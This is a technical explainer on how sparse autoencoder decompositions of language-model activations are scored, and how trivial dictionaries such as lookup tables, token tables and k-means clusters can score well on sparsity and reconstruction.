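# Trivial decompositions of neural networks that score well on sparsity and compression

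## How decompositions are scored and what makes one degenerate

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this research begins with a decomposition, which rewrites a network's activations (the numbers it produces internally while processing an input) as a combination of separate parts. Researchers hope that each part will have a meaning a person can state. Since nobody knows the right parts in advance, researchers judge decompositions by indirect scores, chiefly how few parts each input uses and how closely the parts rebuild the activations.

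Some decompositions do well on these scores for trivial reasons. A list with a separate entry for every input uses one entry per input and reconstructs everything, but it is only a copy of the data. Such cases matter because the scores influence research. The most common tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), has many variants, and Chanin points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that researchers argue for each new one by citing small gains in the scores. Researchers also disagree about how useful SAEs are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting and steering known concepts, and argue that SAEs remain useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for.

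### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

An activation is a vector with one number for each dimension of a layer. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 768 of these numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The individual numbers, or neurons, are often poor parts to decompose an activation into, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

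According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, meaning its own mix of neurons. So many directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, which stored more features than they had dimensions once the features were sparse enough. However, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the days of the week, which lie in a two-dimensional plane.

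If the hypothesis holds, each activation x is roughly a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is the strength of one feature on that input, zero in most cases. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that fits such a sum to data. Its encoder turns the activation into a list z of latent values, and its decoder turns the list back into an activation x̂:

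z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the output, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fix the length of every direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the latent values smaller.

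The L1 penalty pushes all latent values towards zero, even those that ought to be large. A TopK encoder enforces sparsity more directly by keeping the k largest latent values and setting the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Makhzani and Frey (2014) used this method in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied it to large language models in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, training an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. But Hindupur and colleagues observe that a TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, regardless of the input's complexity.

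### The scores and what they stand for

L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Researchers use it as a proxy for interpretability because they expect any one sentence to contain only a few of the many concepts in a whole body of text. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) also gives a practical reason, which is that training can reduce a sparsity penalty but cannot directly optimise human ratings.

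Explained variance is a proxy for completeness. It is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to that of always guessing the average activation. Always guessing the average therefore scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A network may depend heavily on directions that carry little variance, so researchers also run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure the damage to its predictions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the standard suite of SAE evaluations, define loss recovered as

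(H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

where H is the model's loss at predicting the next token: with the reconstruction, with the activation set to zero, and with the original activation. A score of 1 means that the substitution did no harm. The zero baseline makes for flattering numbers, because a model with a layer's activations wiped out predicts so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%. Yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

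Automated interpretability scores are a proxy for how well a human reader understands a latent. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual activation, while SAEBench measures the share of correct predictions. Overly broad descriptions can score well with these methods. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". In an earlier version of the procedure, a description covering every "stop" earned a high score for this latent.

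Dictionary width, the number of latents, is more a setting than a score, but it affects every score. A wider dictionary makes it easier to find a close match to each input, so Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across widths. A plot of L0 against explained variance includes no penalty for width, so it can favor wider dictionaries unless researchers hold width fixed.

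Chanin tested the reliability of six of SAEBench's quality metrics by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking them through training, and, where possible, checking them on synthetic data with known features. Two metrics that measure how deleting selected latents affects a classifier failed the audit because, at some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained. None of the six distinguished between SAEs as cleanly as reconstruction error did. This is a problem because no decomposition can have a lower reconstruction error than a stored copy of the data.

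Another score, description length, uses a count of bits as a proxy for how simple an explanation is, in the sense of Occam's razor. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine someone sending activations to a friend, accurate to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the latent values for each input and, once, the decoder that turns them back into activations. The description length is the total number of bits in both. Unlike L0, it can penalize a large dictionary, because identifying one active latent out of D takes about log₂ D bits and sending the dictionary takes bits too. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar information measure but dropped it because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed.

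### Dense, sparse and local codes

The question of how many units should jointly represent one thing predates SAEs. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes the range of codes that neuroscientists use, ordered by the fraction of units active at a time.

In a dense code, all the units take part in representing each item. N on-off units can then represent 2ᴺ items, but reading one item requires checking all of them, and two items presented together interfere with each other. In a local code, each item has its own unit. This makes the code easy to read, but it holds only N items, and what a system learns about one item does not carry over to any other. Sparse distributed codes fall between the two. Each item activates a small set of units and the sets overlap, so capacity grows quickly and similar items can share units.

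Sparse codes can represent similar items in similar ways, but sparsity alone does not ensure this. Foldiak and Endres point out that assigning each item a small random set of units would produce a sparse code in which similar items still had unrelated codes. For useful generalisation, different units must stand for different aspects of an item, so that a system can respond to the tiger in a scene and ignore the colour of the leaves. Sparseness is a helpful heuristic because most scenes have few causes, but they conclude that it is "not an ultimate goal of encoding".

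*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) makes the same distinction with coloured shapes, an example from Thorpe (1989). A local code has one neuron for every pair of colour and shape. A compositional code has a neuron for each colour and a neuron for each shape, so a red circle activates two neurons. Olah warns that a successful linear probe is poor evidence that a code has separated its concepts. Linear probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to test whether a concept is present. A probe for "red" succeeds on the local code by adding up the neurons for all red things, even though no neuron in that code represents red by itself.

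### A thousand inputs and two dictionaries

A slightly larger version of the coloured shapes example shows how the scores behave. Every input has a colour, a shape and a size, each chosen independently from ten equally likely values, so there are 1,000 possible inputs. Each of the 30 values has its own direction, of length one and perpendicular to the other 29, and the activation for an input is the sum of the directions for its three values.

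| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Inputs that activate each latent | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored: one latent per value | 30 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| Lookup table: one latent per input | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE can take either form. To build the lookup table, the latent for large red circles can sum the activation's components along "large", "red" and "circle", subtract 2, and apply a ReLU. The sum is 3 for a large red circle and at most 2 for any other input, so the latent is 1 for large red circles and 0 for the other 999 inputs.

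Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so both have perfect explained variance and loss recovered. Automated interpretability doesn't separate them either, because "large red circles" is as clear a description as "red things", and a judge given either one will make no mistakes. The table scores better on sparsity, with one active latent per input compared with three for the factored dictionary. It also has a lower L1 penalty. With all directions at length one, the factored latents have values that sum to 3, while the table's single latent has the value √3, about 1.73. The gap is much wider under a TopK encoder with k = 1. The table is still perfect, but the factored dictionary can represent only one attribute and explains a third of the variance, with the offset supplying the average of the other two.

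Only width counts against the table, and a bit count registers width to a degree that depends on how it charges for the dictionary.

Gao and colleagues remark that, in this limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Karvonen and colleagues regard the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. Nobody can build the full table for a language model, since Ayonrinde and colleagues put the number of possible 128-token sequences in GPT-2's vocabulary at 50,257¹²⁸, which has about 600 digits. But coarser tables are feasible, and autoencoders start to behave like them at much less extreme settings. Makhzani and Frey trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on images of handwritten digits. As they lowered k from 70 to 25, the learned features grew from small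 fragments into longer strokes. At k = 10 the features became too global and "do not factor the input into parts". A classifier trained on the features made 1.35% errors at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10. They also saw that, at low k, early training assigned single units to whole groups of examples, much as the clustering method k-means does.

### A working test

A decomposition is degenerate if it scores well by restating or storing the data, without finding parts that inputs share or that reflect the network's computation. The usual scores are not enough to determine whether a given dictionary is degenerate, so researchers have to check other properties.

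One difference is that the factored dictionary reuses latents across inputs. Its latent for "red" fires on 100 inputs that differ in shape and size, while each latent in the lookup table fires on only one.

A decomposition can also be tested on whether it predicts activations for new combinations of attributes. If activations are sums of a colour, a shape and a size, then 28 inputs determine all 1,000: one base input and the 27 that differ from it in a single attribute. To predict the activation for any other combination, add the activations for the three inputs that each set one attribute of the base input to the combination's value, then subtract the base activation twice. The lookup table can't make this prediction. If the large red circle was never recorded, the table has no entry for it, and the nearest entries have one attribute wrong.

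The remaining property is whether the decomposition describes what the network computes. An SAE trains on activations alone, so its latents could describe regularities of the text that the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility and test it by intervening on latents. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding the latent at a high value let them check whether the generated text changed accordingly. The evidence is the match between what activates the latent and how the latent affects the output. An effect alone would prove little, because deleting any direction from an activation is likely to change something.

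A decomposition can have some of these properties without the others, and in that case its connection to the model's computation should count most. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A dictionary could pass tests of reuse and new combinations by capturing only features of the activations. One participant in the discussion under that piece argues that compositional structure in the activations does not show that the model uses it, but concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

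A lookup table can also be the correct account of a network, despite its lack of reuse. It would be if the network stored its thousand combinations in a local code and treated each one differently. Olah notes that a local code lets a single later neuron fire for black circles and white triangles but not for white circles or black triangles. A linear reading of separate colours and shapes cannot make that selection.

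A very narrow latent can still be a valid part of a decomposition. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s", as expected if the model uses the apostrophe to anticipate possessives and contractions such as "let's". Other latents in the same dictionary respond to apostrophes in "I'll" or "don't". If a network has memorised a licence text word for word, a latent that fires only on that text and causes the network to continue it is also a true finding about the network. A dictionary made up entirely of single-token latents is harder to defend, because anyone can already see the tokens in the input.

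## Dictionaries that restate the current token

A dictionary made up entirely of single-token latents is a table with one entry for each token in a model's vocabulary. The table reconstructs each activation as the vector stored for the current token. Like the table of coloured shapes, it has one entry per input. It needs only 50,257 entries for GPT-2, so it is easy to build, and it works on new text because new text contains the same tokens. Its weakness is that it ignores all earlier tokens.

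### Why the current token explains so much

A transformer language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. Later layers bring in information from earlier tokens, but much of the current token's contribution remains.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, measured how much information about the current token remains in a model's activations. They ran each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, preceded only by the usual beginning-of-text marker, and compared the resulting activations with the activations at the last token of about 38,000 longer prompts. In every model and layer tested, the closest match for more than 20% of prompts was the prompt's own last token, or a variant differing only in spacing or capitals. Random guesses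 would almost never succeed, since one of the models, Gemma 2B, has about 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens alone gave a generally adequate approximation of the full activation.

The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* says that these short-context substitutes come close in squared error but do not preserve the model's predictions. The measure it used, cosine similarity, can also be high without explained variance being high, because explained variance does not count what all activations have in common.

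Training data also makes SAEs more likely to learn latents for tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm counted short token sequences in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found that some occur more than a million times as often as others. The training loss adds up errors over all activations, so a latent that helps reconstruct "the" lowers the loss in far more places than a latent for a rare idea. Dooms and Wilhelm compare this to regression on imbalanced data, where a model fits the common cases at the expense of the rare ones. Only one position in each training sequence consists of the marker and a single token, but the imbalance still matters because activations for "the" are similar wherever the word occurs.

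### How much of an ordinary SAE is a token table

Dooms and Wilhelm say on their project page that they got the idea while browsing Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, where most latents seemed to depend on the token and not the context. They then studied a widely used public SAE for GPT-2 small, trained by Joseph Bloom, with 24,576 latents at each layer. They estimate that 35–45% of its latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The groups must overlap, since the shares add up to more than 100% and common pairs consist largely of common tokens.

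Their most direct evidence is a matching test at layer 8 of the 12-layer model. They ran the SAE on isolated tokens and used the responses to predict which tokens would activate each latent in ordinary text. Of the latents, 76% activated on at least one isolated token. Among those, the strongest isolated token matched the latent's behaviour in 39% of cases (about 30% of the whole dictionary), and at least one token matched in 66% (about 50%). The test supports a large role for tokens, but about half the latents had no match. A minority of latents didn't respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

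Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled the first 21 latents at layer 8 by hand. Nine responded to one token or its close variants, such as "told", "With" or "recipe". Four more responded to small collections of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

The SAE's errors follow the same pattern. At layers 5, 8 and 11, its reconstruction error was lower for isolated tokens that were more common in OpenWebText, and these tokens also activated fewer latents, as would be expected if the SAE had memorised them. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens.

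A dictionary of 24,576 latents cannot give each of 50,257 tokens its own latent. According to Dooms and Wilhelm, the most common tokens get their own latents, while rarer ones share with tokens of similar meaning. To see how this changes with width, they counted the tokens that strongly activate each latent in a series of SAEs for layer 8. Small SAEs had too few latents to represent individual tokens or small groups of tokens. Medium SAEs had latents for several tokens each, and many latents in the largest SAEs had narrowed to specific tokens. This narrowing is a form of feature splitting, and it makes a wider SAE more like a token table.

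### Giving the tokens a table of their own

If an SAE spends much of its dictionary on tokens, one remedy is to supply the token information separately. Dooms and Wilhelm call the result a tokenized SAE. It leaves the encoder alone and adds one term to the decoder:

x̂ = W_dec z + b + T(t)

Here t is the current token and T(t) is its row in a lookup table, a vector of the same size as the activation. The sparse latents then need to reconstruct only the part of the activation that the row does not capture.

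Each row starts as a scaled copy of the activation that its token produces in isolation. If the scale is α, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder multiplied by 1 − α, so that the table and the latents both contribute to the reconstruction from the start. Setting α to 0.5 worked well throughout. Training then adjusts the rows along with the other parameters, but the rows have a learning rate up to 100 times higher because each one changes only when its token appears. After training, the rows still contained about 60% of the original activation in GPT-2's middle layers and about half in its later layers.

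On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores six to ten times faster. One tokenized variant in the layer-8 comparison never learned its table because of a human error, so its results are weak evidence about the method.

Dooms and Wilhelm ran a smaller test on Pythia-1.4B, a model about ten times the size of GPT-2 small. They measured how much the model's prediction loss rose, as a fraction of its original loss, when it ran on the reconstruction:

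| Layer | TopK SAE | TopK SAE with token table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The table helped at every layer. The absolute gain stayed near 0.03, but the relative gain halved between layers 12 and 20, which is consistent with the concern that the current token matters less in deeper layers. All of these SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, too few for a firm comparison.

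The remaining latents also seemed to change. Fewer than 5% of the latents in the tokenized SAEs responded to any single token. In a blind study, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each of five SAEs at layer 8 for complexity and consistency. Complexity ranged from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| SAE | Mean complexity | Mean consistency |
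|---|---|---|
| Public SAE by Bloom | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with token table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with token table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

They describe these results as preliminary. The jumps in complexity are large, but the public SAE scored 2.5 without any table, so the two ordinary SAEs they trained for comparison may have been weak baselines. A difference of half a point between means of 20 subjective ratings could easily be noise. Tokenized SAEs also generally had more dead latents (latents that almost never activate) than a plain TopK SAE, and in the worst cases had twice as many.

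### What the lookup term leaves out of the scores

L0 counts only the active entries of z, not the lookup row, so a tokenized SAE uses one more dictionary entry on every input than its L0 suggests. The difference is small at ordinary settings. If a plain SAE needs 40 active latents and a tokenized one needs 30, counting the row makes it 31 and changes the reduction from 25% to 22.5%. But in a very sparse SAE, where the tokenized version might need three latents instead of four, counting the row brings the total back to four.

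Neither an SAE's stated width nor a plot of L0 against reconstruction error shows how much the token table adds to its size. GPT-2's table has 768 numbers per row, or 38.6 million in total. The encoder and decoder of a 12,288-latent SAE together hold 18.9 million, so adding the table triples the SAE's size, as the forum post also states. The paper's appendix says that memory "doubles" for common SAE sizes, which is too low for this one. For someone who wants to send only the decoder, the increase is larger, from 12,288 directions to 62,545, about five times as many.

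The lookup term also lets information bypass the sparse code. An ordinary decoder receives only z, but a tokenized decoder also receives the token's identity. If all 50,257 tokens were equally likely, identifying one would take 15.6 bits. Real text takes fewer bits per token on average because common tokens can have shorter codes. The token's identity adds to the description length only if the receiver doesn't already have the text.

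A commenter on the forum post asked whether the improvement came only from the 50,000 extra entries. The authors replied that a tokenized SAE with 8 latents per activation dimension beats a plain one with 64. In GPT-2 small, the tokenized SAE has 56,401 directions (6,144 latents plus the table), and the plain one has 49,152. These totals are close enough to suggest that the number of entries doesn't fully explain the improvement.

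The comparison had problems, though. A bug had frozen the tables at their starting values in most of that series of tokenized SAEs. The 64-times SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving slightly faster than the others. About a quarter of its latents already resembled table entries, so it was partly learning a table of its own.

The commenter proposed a fairer test against a plain SAE with as many directions as the tokenized one, counting its table entries. The plain SAE would be allowed 30 active latents, against the tokenized SAE's 29 plus the current token's table entry, and both would be trained on 300 million tokens. If they tied, the tokenized SAE would still be preferable because it trains faster and has thousands of entries that are already labelled. If the plain SAE did better, that would mean giving every token a fixed entry is a worse use of the dictionary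 than letting training allocate all the directions. The commenter also noted that the comparison would be inexact even with equal numbers, because a table entry is either on or off while a latent varies in strength. The authors called the suggestion fair and said they would look into it, but reported no result in the thread.

### Accurate descriptions that add nothing to the text

Token latents describe real information in the activation, and a complete account of the activation has to include the token. The forum post reports that, for 128-token prompts, the learned table entry closest to the final activation identified the last token 98% of the time at layer 5 of GPT-2 small and 88% at layer 10.

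Models also use information about the current token in their computation. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) studies small subsets of a model's parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. In GPT-2 large, such a subset contains 0.10% of the parameters outside the embeddings. In full models, the first layer makes a large shift from representing the current token towards representing the next one, and the subnetworks reproduce this shift. A token table can capture it because the table's entries come from the layer under study, after the model has begun turning the token into a prediction.

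In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected latents whose directions closely matched one token's embedding. They removed each latent's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's logit for that token (its score before conversion to a probability). In 178 of 208 layer tests, which covered models of up to 9 billion parameters, removing these latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing control latents of similar strength did.

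Most of the effects were small. About half of the latents tested were for content nouns, and only 13% of those changed the logit by more than 0.1. In LlamaScope SAEs, 96–98% of token latents could be deleted with barely any effect on the token's rank in a readout from the same layer, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. The figures for two other SAE families were mostly between 62% and 71%. A token latent can therefore pass a causal test in one dictionary and look redundant in another for a similar model.

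The latents are still uninformative to someone who can already see the text, but their labels are more useful for tracing computation between layers. A commenter on the forum post observed that if a later latent reads only from a table entry, the information it receives is about the current token. But the entry may represent something broader than that token, since many tokens have nearly parallel entries. For example, a latent that reads from the entry for "9" may be using a direction shared by all numbers.

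A token latent is a success if the goal is to list what the activation contains, but it's poor evidence that an SAE has captured how the model uses context.

### Evidence from larger models

Cho and colleagues also counted single-token latents under a much stricter definition, and found very few. A latent passed if at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations fell on one complete word or its variants, and its second-highest activation was at least 30% below its highest. They report a prevalence of 1.48% for GPT-2 small, 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B, but these figures divide the count over all layers by the width of one layer. In GPT-2, 364 of 294,912 latents passed, or 0.12%, and 91% of those were in the first layer.

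This is the same public SAE in which Dooms and Wilhelm put the share at 35–45%. The gap comes largely from different definitions. Dropping the requirement of a complete word raises the count from 364 to 4,227. The 30% rule excludes some of the clearest cases, because a latent that fired equally strongly on every "told" would fail it. The strict count also leaves out latents shared by several tokens. That count is best read as a lower limit, and its decline with model size may partly reflect differences between the SAEs.

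SAEs do less well on tests of whether their latents track meaning. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on Qwen3.5-9B and sampled 1,000 of them at random. A latent passed if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed. The rest weren't all token latents, since a latent with no consistent pattern would also fail. Training on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens raised the share that passed to 34.8%.

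They also removed cue words such as "wait" and tried to detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. The SAE trained on averaged chunks still caught 66% of cases, while the ordinary SAE caught under 5%.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar dependence on cues. They selected latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of reasoning, and inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the candidates. With a language model's help, they found counterexamples for the remaining latents they examined, and no latent met all their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.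 The criteria were strict, since a latent had to stay active when reasoning text was paraphrased and also not respond to the cue words alone.

Ma and colleagues trace part of this to the sparsity penalty itself. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation has a cue component of size a along one direction, plus a component of typical size b spread randomly over m other directions. The decoder has a perfect direction for each. An L1 penalty with weight λ subtracts λ/2 from every coefficient and sets to zero any that were smaller than that. The cue survives as a − λ/2. The spread component has coefficients of only about b/√m each, so most of them vanish when m is large. The expected squared size of what remains is at most

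b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / 2b

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 0.9 of its size. The bound on the spread component is 48% of its original squared size when m = 100, and 0.3% when m = 900. Tokens can therefore dominate even with balanced training data, because a word such as "wait" is always the same while reasoning takes many forms. The model leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary, so this is a possible cause, not a measured one.

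Another remedy is to reward latents for staying active from one token to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a fifth of the latents in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Simple classifiers could identify a passage's topic and source more accurately from these SAEs' latents than from those of ordinary SAEs, and could identify part of speech about as accurately. But in Wang and colleagues' backtracking test, a temporal SAE too detected under 5% of cases once the cue words were gone.

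### Token baselines in benchmarks

Some recent benchmarks control for words directly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can detect a concept in text, and includes passages that use a related word in an unrelated sense. A detector that responds only to the word will produce false positives on these passages. SAEs were not competitive in this benchmark, although that result also reflects how well each latent's label fits its behaviour. Wang and colleagues compare their SAEs with plain word overlap on the task of matching passages from the same document, and include cases where the passages share few words.

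In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) grouped GPT-2 latents by the network of words around their activations. A simple baseline, a histogram of tokens, gave purer groups overall, with a score of 0.854.

The same idea applies to reconstruction. A stricter version of explained variance would replace the overall average activation with the average for the current token, which is the best guess that any fixed token table can make in squared error:

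1 − (squared error of the SAE) / (squared error of the token averages)

Suppose the token averages explain 60% of the variance and an SAE explains 85%. The SAE explains 25 of the 40 percentage points that the averages leave unexplained, so it would score 62.5%. An SAE that had only relearned the averages would score zero.

Subtracting the table from the score is safer than subtracting it from the encoder's input. When Dooms and Wilhelm removed the token directions before encoding, latents for phrases such as "Golden Gate Bridge" tended to stop responding. Such a latent fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in turn, and each activation depends on both the current token and the context.

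## One latent per cluster

A token table sorts activations by the current token regardless of context, while clustering sorts them by their position in activation space, so "bank" could have different entries in texts about rivers and texts about money. The usual method, k-means, looks for a chosen number K of points, called centroids, and replaces each activation with the nearest one. This kind of compression, called vector quantisation, gives a dictionary with one active entry per input. Informal experiments suggest that it can explain most of the variance in a small language model's activations.

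### K-means as sparse coding

K-means minimises the total squared distance between the activations and their nearest centroids. To write this as sparse coding, make the centroids the columns of a dictionary D and minimise the sum over all activations of

‖x − Dz‖²

where z has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1. L0 is therefore 1, and the code records only which cluster the activation belongs to.

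K-SVD, an older algorithm for learning dictionaries, relaxes both restrictions. It allows several nonzero entries of any value, up to a set number. Like k-means, it alternates between encoding the data and updating the dictionary. To update a column, it takes the inputs that use that column, subtracts what the other columns contribute to them, and finds the direction and coefficients that best fit the remainder. If each input can use only one column, with a coefficient of 1, the best fit for a column is the average of the inputs assigned to it, which is the k-means update.

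A TopK SAE with k = 1 can sort activations into the same clusters as k-means. The nearest centroid μ is the one with the largest value of

μ·x − ‖μ‖²/2

because the remaining term in the squared distance, ‖x‖², is the same for every centroid. An encoder can compute this value by using the centroids as its weights and −‖μ‖²/2 as its biases. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, derive a more general version of this correspondence. The SAE has slightly more freedom than k-means, because its active latent can vary in strength.

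Training can also push an SAE towards clustering unintentionally. In Makhzani and Frey's experiments, the hidden units that captured whole groups of examples early in training kept being selected as the most active, and the others stopped learning. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by lowering k, the number of units kept active for each example, from 100 to 15 over the first half of training.

### Why combinations need so many clusters

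A perfect clustering of the coloured shapes reproduces the lookup table, using 1,000 centroids where the factored dictionary uses 30 directions. In general, representing m independent attributes with n values each takes mn directions in a factored dictionary or nᵐ centroids in a clustering.

K-means can still score well with fewer centroids. Ten centroids, one for each colour, explain a third of the variance in the example. A hundred, one for each pair of colour and shape, explain two thirds. Each additional third requires ten times as many centroids, so explained variance grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of centroids. If there were ten attributes instead of three, 100 directions would be enough for a perfect reconstruction, but k-means would need ten billion centroids. With 10,000 centroids, it could distinguish every combination of four attributes and explain 40% of the variance.

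These figures assume that every attribute contributes equally to the variance and that all combinations are equally common. K-means needs fewer centroids if a few attributes dominate, because it then only has to cover their combinations, or if most combinations never occur. A high k-means score therefore doesn't rule out a compositional code, but it does mean that a short list of typical activations captures most of the variance.

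### Informal results on Pythia-70M and GPT-2

One interpretability researcher tested k-means on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. He posted the weekend experiment on a forum and warned that he had not checked it to the standard of a paper. At layers 3 and 4, he fitted about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to either 100,000 or one million activations. He chose the cluster counts to match the widths of public SAEs from the SAEBench suite.

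K-means explained 72–87% of the variance with its single active latent, comparable to the plain SAEs in the suite, although better SAEs often exceeded 90%. He also tried applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, before clustering. This let the description use more than one number per activation and did roughly as well as the plain SAEs. On a quick look, the clusters seemed to contain related words and contexts, much like the inputs that activate an SAE latent.

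The first version of the post made the stronger claim that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match it. Commenters found two mistakes. He had not subtracted the mean when computing the total variance, which mattered little. The larger problem was that the k-means scores and the published SAE scores used different definitions of explained variance. After correcting this, he considered the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and noted that the k-means and SAE scores fell roughly on a straight line on a log plot. He also suspected that the SAEs he had compared against were weak.

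A commenter who tried to reproduce the Pythia result got only 60%, or 72% with the original poster's formula. On GPT-2, the commenter found that 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents. These were also quick checks, and the commenter advised caution. Even so, both sets of results suggest that a cluster label alone captures most of the variance that an SAE captures, though they don't show why.

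### What random data would score

The original poster got similar scores of 70–85% when he tried k-means on random data, but he had not checked the code and told readers not to trust it. If the finding were right, a high score would not require any structure in the activations.

For data that vary equally in all directions, it cannot be right. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how much error remains after compressing data to a given number of bits, sets a limit on the variance that K centroids can explain in fresh Gaussian data with d independent dimensions of equal variance:

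1 − K^(−2/d)

With K = 16,384 and d = 512, the limit is 3.7% of the variance. Scoring the centroids on the data used to fit them would inflate the result. If 100,000 points share 16,384 centroids, each centroid has about six points, and averaging random groups of that size already explains 16% of the variance. Choosing the groups well would explain more, but still less than half, because random points in 512 dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart.

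SAEs have a much higher limit on the same data. Suppose a TopK SAE in 512 dimensions has 1,024 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each dimension. By keeping the 32 largest components of each input, it would explain about 32% of the variance. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit at only about 6%, on the grounds that 32 active latents can represent 32 of the 512 dimensions, but an SAE can choose different latents for each input. An SAE can therefore beat k-means by a wide margin on data with neither clusters nor composition, simply because its code carries more information.

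### Concentrated variance

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, accounts for 81.9% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-70M and 96.9% in GPT-2. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values at a few token positions, often the first in the text.

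K-means can capture massive activations with few centroids. About 1.4% of the GPT-2 tokens that Delisle and Tan examined had these very large activations. If the massive activations were all alike, a dictionary with one centroid for them and one for everything else would capture the dominant direction. It would explain almost 97% of the variance but distinguish only two kinds of token.

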